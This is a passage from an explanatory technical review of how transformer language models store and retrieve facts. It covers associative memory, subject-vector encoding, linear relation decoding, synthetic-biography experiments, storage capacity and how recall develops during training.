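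### Why there may be no steps to find

The fourth post from Google DeepMind argues that the task may explain the failure. Suppose a model has to learn randomly assigned colours for many points. No general property of a point helps predict its colour, so the model can only memorise each one. The post calls a property of a single example a microfeature ("is Michael Jordan") and a property that many examples share a macrofeature ("first name is George"). In pure memorisation, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps the model find the answer.

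Researchers usually explain a circuit by showing that each step computes a meaningful intermediate property. An image classifier, for instance, may detect edges before it detects objects. Pure memorisation has no useful intermediate properties. Researchers can still describe each neuron exactly, as a table with one number per athlete, perhaps 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The output combines thousands of these tables, which training has adjusted so that the right sport has the highest total for each name. This description is complete, but it is no shorter or clearer than the list of facts.

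Matching athletes to sports isn't pure memorisation, because the last token of a name gives some indication of the sport even before the first layer. The name's cultural origin may also help. A model could represent such rules of thumb in a readable way. Google DeepMind expects the limit to apply only to the part of the task that these rules don't cover, and judges that the rules alone could not explain Pythia's accuracy.

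The argument leaves some explanations open. A hand-built associative memory has no meaningful intermediate properties either, yet its inventors can explain it fully because they know the rule that produced its weights and can calculate when it will fail. Nanda and colleagues accept that a trained MLP might have some organising principle like this. They suggest that its neurons could be many weak classifiers whose outputs add up, but they have no efficient way to search all such possibilities. They also trained MLPs with one or two layers to assign random labels to pairs of integers, and report that these were no easier to interpret than Pythia. This suggests that the messiness of real language isn't the only obstacle, but they did not publish the details, so it's hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

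### Distributed storage and associative memory

Pythia's early MLPs behave like an associative memory, taking in a vector for a name and outputting a vector that contains the sport. But any working lookup table would do this, and by the theorem of Garcia and colleagues, any MLP counts as an associative memory. The label is therefore informative only with a claim about the keys, the values or how the weights combine them.

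*Fact Finding* found no lookup table of the most specific kind, in which each athlete has a neuron whose key matches that athlete's name. Many neurons over several layers contribute to each answer, and most facts about the same person depend on different neurons. With 50,000 neurons and 1,500 athletes, Pythia would have had room for such a table, although the same layers must also serve many other facts.

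This is consistent with associative memory in the theoretical sense, because the memories in the theory are distributed too. In the matrix memory, every fact affects almost every entry. An MLP near its capacity holds far more facts than it has neurons, so facts must share neurons. Someone who inspected its neurons one by one would also fail to find one for Michael Jordan, even though its designer could write down exactly how it stores his sport.

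The theoretical constructions also retrieve a fact in one MLP, while Pythia builds up the answer over several, with later ones using the results of earlier ones. The constructions assume random keys, while Pythia's vectors for names already carry some information about the sport and depend on whether the name is familiar. Neither difference rules out an associative memory, since each layer could hold part of one and training could have improved the keys. But they do mean that the single-layer constructions don't describe Pythia's lookup as it stands.

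More recent work still uses the key-value reading. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), for example, applies it to how models do arithmetic. Another approach replaces neurons with better units. Sparse autoencoders describe a model's internal vectors as combinations of many features, few of which are active at once. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends the original neurons against this alternative. Nanda and colleagues doubted that sparse autoencoders would solve their problem, though they hadn't tried them. A feature for "plays basketball" would describe what the MLPs produce, but not how their weights compute it from "Michael" and "Jordan".

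In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), Dugan and colleagues still describe the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. Their constructed MLPs and the one-layer theory suggest a test that the *Fact Finding* experiments didn't include. If Pythia's MLPs work like these associative memories, its mistakes should come from interference between stored facts, and it should be more likely to name the wrong sport for an athlete whose internal vector overlaps strongly with those of players in another sport. This test could provide evidence for or against an associative memory even if no individual neuron has a meaning of its own.

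## Learned subject vectors, with the MLP as selector

In the one-layer theory of associative memory, every token has a fixed random vector, so only the attention and MLP weights can store facts. In ordinary training, the embeddings change too. A model can then store the attributes of s17 in s17's own vector, and the MLP only has to select the requested one. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can recall facts this way, and found that trained models do something very similar.

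### A vector that contains its own answers

Suppose there are two relations, and the answer for s17 is a902 under r1 and a44 under r2. Each answer has a code made of 1s and −1s, shortened here to three entries:

a902 = (1, −1, 1)

a44 = (−1, −1, 1)

The vector for s17 contains both codes, followed by a 0. The vector for a relation is 0 everywhere except in the last entry, which holds the relation's number:

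s17 = (1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0)

r1 = (0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1)

At the relation's position, attention adds the two vectors, which gives (1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 1). The MLP then processes each block of three entries. If the prompt contains relation j, it turns an entry x in block b into

ReLU(x − 2|j − b|) − ReLU(−x − 2|j − b|)

In the block that matches the relation, j − b is 0 and the formula returns x unchanged. In any other block, the MLP subtracts at least 2 from a number that is at most 1, so both terms are 0. Adding up the blocks gives (1, −1, 1), the code for a902. For a prompt with r2, the same weights return the code for a44.

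These MLP weights don't depend on the facts. If the answer for s17 under r2 changed from a44 to a7, only the vector for s17 would have to change. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a subject's vector as a superposition, or sum, of the vectors for its attributes, each moved into its own part of the space. A trained model doesn't need tidy blocks, as long as the parts can be separated.

The codes have to be long enough to keep N answers apart. The proof uses codes with 6 log₂ N entries, chosen so that the overlap between two different codes is at most three quarters of a code's overlap with itself. With R relations, the vectors need

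d = 6R log₂ N + 1

dimensions, or O(R log N), which means that d grows at most in proportion to R log N. The width of the MLP grows at the same rate. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives 1,153 dimensions, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96.

The theorem assumes that every relation is a bijection onto one shared pool of answers and that each subject is a single token with its own trainable vector. The result is most useful when there are far fewer relations than subjects. The total number of parameters is still similar to that in the theory with random embeddings, because the embedding table has a row for every subject. The facts are now stored in this table, which the model reads one row at a time, rather than in weights that it uses on every token.

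A second construction has no MLP and uses R attention heads, one for each relation. If the prompt contains r1, the head for r1 attends to the subject and copies the first block of the subject's vector. Otherwise it attends to the relation token, whose blocks contain only zeros. A deeper version needs only two heads per layer, but 1 + log₂ R layers (five for 16 relations). The first layer copies the subject's vector to the relation's position, and each later layer reads one binary digit of the relation's number and erases half of the remaining blocks.

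These versions are closer to attribute extraction in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where attention heads do most of the selecting. Unlike the attention-only design of Nichani and colleagues, they also work when relations share answers, because the relation controls what the heads read instead of adding to the scores of candidate answers. The main experiments on single facts used fixed, uniform attention, so they couldn't show whether training would produce such heads.

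Recall becomes even easier if no two facts share an answer. The vector for each answer can then be the sum of a code for its subject and a code for its relation. Attention produces this vector by adding the two tokens in the prompt, so the model needs neither an MLP nor a separate block for each relation.

### What trained models learn

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, with vectors of 32 to 768 dimensions. Models with at least 128 dimensions learned every fact, whatever the number of relations. As a control, they froze the subjects' input vectors at random values and trained the rest of the model. These models needed at least 512 dimensions to learn 16 relations.

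They also varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations and only 64 hidden units in the MLP. The dimension d needed for 95 percent accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were learned, and roughly in proportion to that number when they were frozen. When the MLP's width grew with d, the d needed by the frozen models grew roughly with the square root of the number of subjects. This makes sense if those models store facts in the MLP, because the number of weights in an MLP whose width grows with d is proportional to d².

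To see what the learned vectors contain, the researchers fitted a matrix for each relation that maps a subject's vector to the vector of its answer. On subjects held out from the fitting, these linear readouts were almost perfect in every model with enough dimensions, and at chance for frozen vectors. Because the facts are random, a held-out subject's answer can't be inferred from other subjects' answers, so it must be encoded in that subject's own vector.

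As a causal test, Ravfogel and colleagues used the readout matrix to compute the smallest change to the vector that should replace the answer to one relation. They then checked whether the model gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others. The score combining both checks was high in all models with enough capacity. They tried several simplified versions of each readout matrix and reported the best score, so the results are somewhat inflated.

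The most convincing experiment replaced all the facts at once. The researchers drew new random bijections and froze the trained model, including its MLP. They then gave each subject a new vector, the shortest one from which the readouts would return the new answers. The model answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. A model whose MLP stored the old subject-answer pairs would have scored near chance, as the control models with frozen embeddings did.

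By contrast, Garcia and colleagues changed a model's facts by swapping its MLP. But they had put the facts in the MLP themselves, whereas in these models the location was left to training, and the facts ended up in the embeddings.

### Errors when the vectors are too small

With too few dimensions, the blocks for different relations have to overlap. The MLP should then return a mixture of the subject's attributes and sometimes choose the wrong one. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with 16 relations and compared learned and frozen embeddings at similar accuracy.

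| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that give the subject's attribute for another relation | Median rank of the right answer in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 13 |
| learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

At 48 dimensions, the model with learned embeddings gave an average of 36 percent of the probability to the right answer and 34 percent to the subject's other attributes. A wrong answer chosen at random would be one of those other attributes only 0.37 percent of the time. The type of error a model makes is therefore evidence of how it stores facts, even if we don't look inside it.

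Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that their models' errors resemble factual hallucinations in language models, such as confusing one capital city with another. But confusing capitals gives the right kind of answer for the wrong subject. The closest category in their count, answers that belong to one of the ten most similar subjects, made up only about 3 percent of the errors. The typical error was equivalent to naming the president of France when asked for its capital. Confusing capitals is more like the early stage of training that Nichani and colleagues described, in which predictions depend only on the relation. Ravfogel and colleagues leave tests on pretrained models to future work.

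### Geometric and associative memory

Learned embeddings can also contain information that isn't in any single training example. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two ways to memorise that tokens u and v occur together. One is associative memory, as in the one-layer theory, where a matrix stores the pairs. The other is geometric memory, where the arrangement of the vectors g stores them:

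score of v after u = g(u) · g(v)

Their main task uses a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. The model memorises every link between neighbouring nodes, in both directions. It also learns the complete route from the centre to the end of some paths. The researchers then test the model by naming the end of another path and asking for the first node on the route to it.

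Transformers succeeded on unseen paths with up to 100 percent accuracy in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, even when training on paths covered only the first node. With an associative memory, this task would be very hard to learn from feedback on the final result alone, because the model would have to work back from the end of the path one lookup at a time. The two ends of a path had more similar embeddings than nodes on different paths, so the model may have found the first node by similarity, without retracing the path. This pattern also appeared in models that had memorised only the links, and models with frozen embeddings failed at the task.

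It's not obvious why training produces this arrangement. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several explanations:

- The path questions might force the model to learn the geometry. But it also appears without them.
- The model might be unable to store the links any other way. But on small graphs, the same architectures can memorise them with frozen embeddings.
- Associative memory might be harder for training to find. But wide models found it in about two steps on small graphs, while the geometry took about 100.
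- The geometry might be a more compact description. But for sparse graphs like these, associative memory takes the same amount of information or at most twice as much.

They found part of an answer in a simpler model, which has an embedding table and no layers between input and output. Its vectors settled into a few main directions that reflect the overall shape of the graph, even when the vectors had many more dimensions than the graph had nodes. But this model cannot use the associative method, so the result can't explain why deeper models learn the geometric one instead.

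The same question applies to the models of Ravfogel and colleagues. At 512 dimensions or more, the other weights can handle all 65,536 facts, as the frozen control shows, yet models with trainable embeddings still store the facts in the subject vectors. Limited capacity alone therefore doesn't explain why the facts are stored there.

However, one geometry encodes distances between nodes in a connected graph, while the other encodes the random answers for each subject. Noroozizadeh and colleagues think that associative memory is enough to explain recall of unconnected facts, and that the geometric view is necessary only when facts depend on one another. They studied small and medium-sized models trained on symbols, and say that extending their work to natural language is far from straightforward.

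### Linear decoding in pretrained models

In the worked example, the selector is a linear map once the relation is fixed, since it keeps one block and discards the rest. One can look for similar maps in a pretrained model. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did this for 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J. They took the vector s at the last subject token in an earlier layer and the vector o from which the model predicts the answer, and approximated everything in between as

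o ≈ βWs + b

W is a matrix of derivatives that shows how small changes to s affect o. The researchers averaged W and b over eight examples of the relation. W tends to underestimate the size of the changes, and the factor β compensates for this. The researchers then applied the formula to new subjects and measured its faithfulness, the share of cases in which it gave the same top word as the full model. W comes from the model's own computation, so the method uses no trained probe that could learn the task by itself.

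For nearly half of the relations, faithfulness was above 60 percent. It was much lower when the linear methods started from the subject's original embedding, so the early layers must first put the subject's vector into a suitable form. For some relations, the linear methods failed at every layer. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time. The linear methods did worst mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies.

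Hernandez and colleagues also tested the maps causally. They inverted the map for "plays the instrument" to calculate a change to GPT-J's vector for Miles Davis that should turn its answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". In the relations they examined most closely, such edits worked about as well as inserting the vector of a real guitarist, so the model evidently uses the information that the map extracts. But the score counts only the edited relation, so a successful edit could also have changed other facts about Miles Davis. The score for the toy models also requires the subject's other answers to stay the same.

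In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked why some relations are much easier to decode than others. In OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness was 87.5 percent for a country's capital but 7.5 percent for a person's father. They used a similar method to read what the model associates with a subject, replacing the relation with the neutral prompt "is known for". Relations whose answers ranked high in this readout tended to have higher faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.74 over 28 relations. The correlation was positive in all seven models they tested. Linear decoding therefore seems to depend heavily on how prominent the answer already is in the subject's vector.

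For fathers, mothers and chief executives, faithfulness was even lower than this readout predicted. These relations are the closest to the bijections in the toy models, because nearly every subject has its own answer out of hundreds of possible ones. Linear decoding works almost perfectly on the toy bijections, but in pretrained models it works worst on these relations. Capitals are also one-to-one, but that dataset contains only 24 well-known countries.

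Some of the difficulty comes from the measurements. Most of these studies score only the first token of an answer. For the university a person attended, OLMo answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so matching that word is little evidence of recall. The model may also identify the wrong subject, before any relation is involved. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing service.

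Other results suggest that real relations don't have separate slots like those in the toy vectors. Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant b for capitals with the subject term βWs for largest cities. The mixture gave the capital for 12 of 22 countries, as many as the original map, even though none of these capitals was the country's largest city. In the toy construction, using the part for another relation would give that relation's answer. However, this experiment recombined linear approximations rather than intervening on the model, and it covered only two pairs of relations.

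Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, likewise found that maps trained for one relation often work for another. They compressed 47 maps, which would normally have 788 million parameters in total, to under a million with little loss of accuracy. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as an associated country, that several relations share. Random bijections have nothing in common, so sharing parts of a vector in this way would not have helped the toy models. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, found that rewording a question can also change how well a linear map works, though they tested mostly properties of sentences, such as tense.

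### Probes of five pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the structure of their toy vectors in five pretrained models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 14B. They used Claude to compile facts about 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and told it to leave out any entity it was unsure about. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to turn the subject's vector into the output vector for the first token of the answer. They tested each probe on subjects it hadn't seen in training.

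The main measure is mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for an answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. For people, it averaged 0.69 over the five models at the best layer and 0.44 at layer 0, before any processing. For the other categories, the best-layer scores ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.58 for companies. Scores generally rose through the middle layers, which fits the gradual enrichment that Geva and colleagues observed.

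Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx in three of the models, using facts that each model knew, to check that the result didn't depend on their dataset. The right answer ranked first in 53 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 percent for a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Accuracy was about 85 percent for the languages a person speaks but 30 to 40 percent for their place of birth.

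These probes are only correlational, and they are weaker evidence than even the readouts in the toy models because real facts are partly predictable. A probe trained on other people can learn that certain kinds of names usually belong to Italian speakers, which may explain part of the score at layer 0. The higher scores in later layers suggest that the models add information, but they don't show that each attribute has its own part of the vector or that later layers select it as the toy MLP does.

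### Where the facts are in a deep model

In the toy model, the embedding table has a row for s17, and training can store its attributes there. A pretrained model has no row for Pietro Mennea. Its rows for Piet, ro, Men and nea are shared with every other name or word that contains those pieces, so they can't hold all the facts about him. The model has to compute his vector each time it processes the name, and the weights that do this must supply his sport and birthplace.

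The knockout experiments on GPT-2 XL and the work on athletes in Pythia both suggest that early and middle MLPs supply many of these attributes. In the toy model, learned embeddings remove the need for an MLP to store facts, but a deep model still needs MLPs to store them at an earlier stage. Rohweder and colleagues similarly suggest that lookups in the early and middle layers could enrich the subject, and that the geometric account could then describe the enriched vector from which the relation selects. The two theories would apply to different stages of recall.

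If so, we can learn little from the small MLP in the toy theory about how many parameters a pretrained model needs for its facts. The bound on d is still relevant, because an enriched vector also has limited room for attributes. The later layers might also act as a general selector, which researchers could check by adapting the frozen-MLP test. They could write a whole new set of attributes into the vector at the last subject token, leave the weights unchanged, and ask about each attribute in turn. Hernandez and colleagues did this for one attribute at a time, and we could expect the full version to work only for relations with a usable linear map.

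The toy account fits less well even in a one-layer model when names span several words. Ravfogel and colleagues trained such a model on about 184,000 English sentences containing the same real facts they used for the probes, with each word as a token. It answered 99.4 percent of a sample correctly, but linear readouts from its input vectors were correct only 71 percent of the time. When they gave every subject and answer a single token in a similar experiment, the readouts exceeded 97 percent. A one-layer model can't enrich the subject before attention moves it, so it has to combine the words of a name at the position where it predicts the answer. Its MLP may therefore store part of what the single-token model keeps in its embeddings.

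## Synthetic biographies with full names and varied sentences

Unlike a one-layer model, a deeper toy model can combine the words of a name before it predicts the answer. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained such models, 12-layer transformers, on text much closer to ordinary English. The training data consisted entirely of biographies they wrote for 100,000 invented people. Because they controlled every sentence in it, they could test how the wording of a fact in training affects where a model stores it, which can't be done with a model already trained on the web.

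### The invented people

Each person has a first, middle and last name from pools of 400, 400 and 1,000 English names, and no two people share a full name. About 100 people share each surname, so the model needs the whole name to identify someone. The number of tokens per name varies, as it does with real names.

For each person, Allen-Zhu and Li randomly chose a birth date from 67,200 options, a birth city from 200, a university from 300, a major from 100 and an employer from 263. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, follows from the employer. The biography of Anya Briar Forger gives her full name in the first sentence and continues with sentences such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." Each attribute has about 50 sentence templates.

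Like earlier toy datasets, this one simplifies facts by giving each person exactly one answer per relation and most relations their own set of answers. But the relations are far from one-to-one, since about 1,000 people share each major. The random pairing rules out the shortcuts that complicate CounterFact.

To test recall, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked the same kinds of questions about the other half. They had trained each model on these people's biographies but not on questions about them.

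### One wording or five

When each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the model memorised the text, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99 percent accuracy, but it answered only 9.7 percent of the new questions correctly. A larger model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better. The exception was questions about birth dates, which always came directly after the name in the biographies. The model answered 33 percent of these correctly.

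Giving each person five biographies with different wording and sentence order raised accuracy to 96.6 percent. To see what had changed inside the model, Allen-Zhu and Li froze it and trained linear classifiers on its last-layer vectors, with a small adjustment to the embeddings. The classifiers predicted all six attributes from the position just before each attribute in the text.

| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly | Employer readable before any attribute appears |
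|---|---|---|
| one, fixed order | 9.7% | about 2% |
| five wordings, fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The second column averages all six attributes, while the third covers only the first token of the employer's name, for which guessing the most common one scores 1.5 percent. In the model trained on one biography per person, the employer could not be read until the position just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that this model had tied the employer to the preceding details. It had learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied at MIT, works for Meta", which does not help answer a question that gives only the name.

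A model could also score low on this test because it looks up the employer only after reading words such as "had a professional role at". But such a model should be able to learn to answer questions, which state the relation, and the single-biography model couldn't. A further probe used only the person's full name as input. Its accuracy closely followed question accuracy across the training sets, which supports the same conclusion.

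Varying the order of sentences helps even when their wording stays the same. Five orderings of the same six sentences gave 70 percent accuracy on questions, compared with 4.4 percent for a single random ordering. With five wordings in a fixed order, using the full name in every sentence instead of pronouns raised the early readability of the employer from 5.5 to 98.1 percent. The model seems to attach a fact to whatever predicts it most reliably and easily in the training text. A model trained to fill in blanks, like BERT, had trouble for a similar reason. It could predict "Bellevue" from the neighbouring "WA", so training did little to make it connect the city with the person.

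The experiments show that varied training text causes facts to become retrievable, because the researchers changed only the text. The evidence that the facts are encoded at the name is correlational, and it comes from the last layer, so it doesn't show which layers or components encode them there. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes a careful version of such a readout, trained on some of the people the model has read about and tested on others, with a third group that neither the model nor the readout has seen. Since attributes are independent of names, success on the second group can't come from guessing.

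### What this implies for pretrained models

The model trained on varied biographies resembles GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where many attributes are also readable at the end of the subject's name. Web text describes well-known people in many different ways, which may be why those models developed subject enrichment. But Meng et al. and Geva et al. studied only facts that their models completed correctly, which would usually exclude facts that a model can recite in their original context but can't retrieve from the name. Subject enrichment may therefore describe well-covered facts better than it describes memorised facts in general.

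Real data also mixes famous people with obscure ones. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a group of people who had only one each. They then fine-tuned the model on questions only about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the other people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their biographies hadn't changed. When the language model Llama wrote the biographies in freer prose, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent. Probes suggested that the model now attached the ordinary people's attributes to their names too.

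The model evidently learned a way of storing facts from the celebrity biographies and used it for everyone. This makes it more plausible that a pretrained model stores obscure facts in the same way as famous ones. However, general text from Wikipedia and books, used instead of the celebrity biographies, improved the model's English but not its recall of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li note that later work by Jiang and colleagues confirmed their results on a pretrained model, Llama-7B. The later work supports the link between training text and question answering in a pretrained model, but extending the claim about storage would require probing Llama's name tokens.

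### Why variety moves attention to the name

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation based on a simplified one-layer transformer. In their model, each token in the prompt adds points to the possible answers, and attention sets how much each token counts. They prove that training leads the model to attend less to a token that occurs with a wide and even range of answers, because such a token does little to identify the right one. Varied biographies make the template words occur with more answers, so the model attends less to those words and more to the name.

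In trained one-layer models, the attention a token received correlated negatively with this measure of variety, with coefficients below −0.8. Wang and colleagues also found the effect on accuracy when they trained multi-layer Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. On biographies with new wording, the Pythia model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly 94.7 percent of the time after training on five biographies per person, and 15.4 percent after training on one. For Qwen, the figures were 95.1 and 13.8 percent.

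The theory explains attention patterns better than it explains fact retrieval. Each part of a name adds its points separately, so the model can't respond specifically to the combination of "Anya", "Briar" and "Forger". Pythia 2.8B uses several MLP layers to solve this same problem when it recalls Michael Jordan's sport.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, looked for the parts of a network that fail when the wording doesn't vary enough. They trained four-layer models on 100 pairs of tokens, scattered among filler that followed one of ten statistical templates, and chose how many templates each fact appeared in. All the models eventually recalled facts in the templates where they had seen them, though more variety slowed this down. Facts that had appeared in very few templates could remain unrecoverable in new ones, however long the models trained. A moderate amount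 of variety therefore worked best after a short training run, while the benefits of the most varied data appeared later.

They then took components from a model trained on varied data, put them into a new model, and trained the rest on data with little variety. This repaired recall in new templates only when they transplanted both the input embeddings and the output matrix. The result is causal evidence that the failure in these models comes from poor token vectors, and it fits Ravfogel and colleagues' finding that subject vectors can hold facts. But each fact here links one token to another, with no relation. A model that reads full names has no single embedding to repair for each person, so training would have to improve the layers that compute the person's vector.

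Varied wording also helps when a model learns facts one after another. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on a repeated statement with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Repetition left a large gap in accuracy on new questions about the facts, and varied examples narrowed it to 3 or 4 points. Even with repetition, the model could often give an approximately correct answer, so a strict score may overstate how much knowledge was missing.

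### How many facts fit

None of these failures on single biographies comes from a lack of space. One can calculate the information in a biography from the number of possible values:

log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 47 bits

The employer determines the city of work, so the city adds no information. The attributes of 100,000 people contain about 4.7 million bits, and the names add some more.

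In part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used this kind of calculation to measure how much a model can store. They trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million people and estimated the minimum number of bits needed to account for each model's accuracy. After enough training, GPT-2-type models stored about 2 bits per parameter across different depths, widths and kinds of data. At that rate, storing the attributes of 100,000 people would take only 2.3 million parameters, while the standard model in part 3.1 had 124 million.

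The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit. Capacity also depends on clean data. When the training text contained seven times as many tokens of "junk" as of useful biographies, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token before every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A pretrained model's training data is not this uniform, so the 2-bit figure does not measure how many facts it actually holds.

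*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the estimate with one of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which Morris and colleagues published in 2025, and takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. Another result in part 3.3 is relevant to where facts are stored. With 1,000 exposures, even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits per parameter. Attention and embeddings can therefore store facts about people with multi-token names, not just about the single-token subjects that Nichani and colleagues studied. This doesn't show that they store most facts in models with MLPs, such as GPT-2 XL.

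### The plateau before the facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used similar biographies to study how recall develops during training. Their main model has eight layers and 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings. It learned in three phases. First it learned general statistics, such as which universities exist and how common they are, so it could name a plausible university but not the right one for a given person. Its performance on attributes then stayed almost level for a long time. It learned which attributes belonged to whom only after this plateau. The one-layer theory of Nichani and colleagues predicts a similar stage, in which answers depend only on the relation.

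The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. If training draws people evenly, doubling their number halves how often the model sees each one, so a plateau twice as long means the model needs to see each person about the same number of times before it starts to learn the facts.

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model uses this time to build the attention patterns it needs for recall. Ordinary activation patching can't test this, because it changes a model that has finished learning. They therefore patched attention during training:

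1. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at different times.
2. They trained a new model from the beginning, but replaced its attention patterns with those that a saved copy produced for the same text.
3. The new model still had to learn everything else, including what to copy from each position and what its MLPs should do. The researchers measured how quickly it learned the attributes.

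Patterns from later in the reference model's plateau helped the new model learn the facts sooner. So the reference model was making progress during the plateau, even though its answers hardly improved. This is causal evidence that suitable attention patterns speed up the learning of facts. The researchers also observed that, over the plateau, the model attended increasingly to the name tokens when about to predict an attribute.

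It makes sense that attention has to come first. If the position that predicts the employer receives little information about the name, the model can learn little about that person from its prediction error. Once attention brings in the name, the model can learn something specific from each biography. Zucchet and colleagues also found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. The frequent people may help the model build a circuit that it can use for everyone, much as the celebrities did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

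The results agree with the three-step account of recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but they aren't fully independent of it. Zucchet and colleagues took their hypothesised circuit from studies of pretrained models and then tested it partly through attention patterns. Their findings show that the toy model is compatible with the circuit, which is weaker evidence than finding the same circuit without looking for it.

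Attention to the name would also have to rise if the model retrieved only the person's identity there and looked up the employer in an MLP at the final position. Attention patterns can't distinguish this from retrieving an employer already encoded at the name. Allen-Zhu and Li's probing results support the view that models trained on varied biographies encode the employer at the name, but restoring MLP outputs at the last name token, as Meng and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

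### Whether new facts erase old ones

Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on new people, which quickly made the models worse at recalling facts about the original people. They describe this as corruption of the stored memories. In an associative memory, it could happen because new facts change the same weights that hold the old ones.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) explains the early part of this loss differently. New biographies use the same templates as old ones, so the model retrieves new and old facts using similar internal vectors. If the new answers also lie close together in the output space, learning them shifts the model's outputs for everyone in the same direction. The paper calls this a common shift and reports that it causes the initial forgetting in transformers trained on biographies. The old facts could therefore still be largely intact, so a sudden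 drop in accuracy after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the weights no longer store them.

Wang and colleagues conclude from their one-layer theory that penalising changes to the weights slows forgetting but doesn't change where training ends up, whereas mixing in even a small share of old data does. Their experiments with multi-layer models on invented biographies agreed with this. These results are more informative about how to preserve facts than about which component stores them.

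### Recall during the training of OLMo-7B

OLMo-7B, a 32-layer open model, is one of the few large models released with enough intermediate snapshots to show how recall develops. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) examined 40 snapshots, from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens of training, and the final model at 2.7 trillion. The study used 160 well-known facts in ten relations, such as the capital of Canada and the director of *The Godfather*.

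OLMo first reached 80 percent accuracy after about 104 billion tokens on relations that Hakimi and colleagues class as location-based, and after about 293 billion on relations whose answer is a person's name. The right name was usually among the model's ten highest-ranked answers slightly before it reliably came first, so the model often learned last to choose between plausible candidates. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names take longer because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places.

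To find which parts of the model were involved, they traced the contributions to each predicted token back through the network and kept those above a threshold. They call a component general if it contributes throughout the sentence. Others contribute mainly to the answers for one relation or to the answer for a single fact.

Between the first and last snapshots compared, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads appeared first, and the number specific to a relation or fact later rose from 19 to 177. The set of fact-specific heads kept changing, with an overlap of only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 even between the last intermediate snapshot and the final model. Most MLPs stayed general, though many shifted towards particular relations at about the time accuracy passed 80 percent.

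The contrast between changeable heads and stable MLPs comes partly from the method. Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer's MLP as one component, and they acknowledge that a large unit is more likely to look general. They also used a threshold of 0.9 for MLPs and 0.1 for heads. The evidence is correlational, since they measured contributions without removing any component. It also doesn't show whether heads had learned to attend to subjects before the MLPs learned facts about them.

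OLMo's accuracy shows no plateau like that of the biography models, but an early plateau could have ended before the first snapshot, which was taken after 20 billion tokens. Natural text also repeats some facts far more often than others. Uneven repetition shortened the plateau in the biography models, and in OLMo different facts may also have become retrievable at different times, which would smooth the average. Testing these explanations would require earlier snapshots and measuring the loss on facts that appear about equally often.

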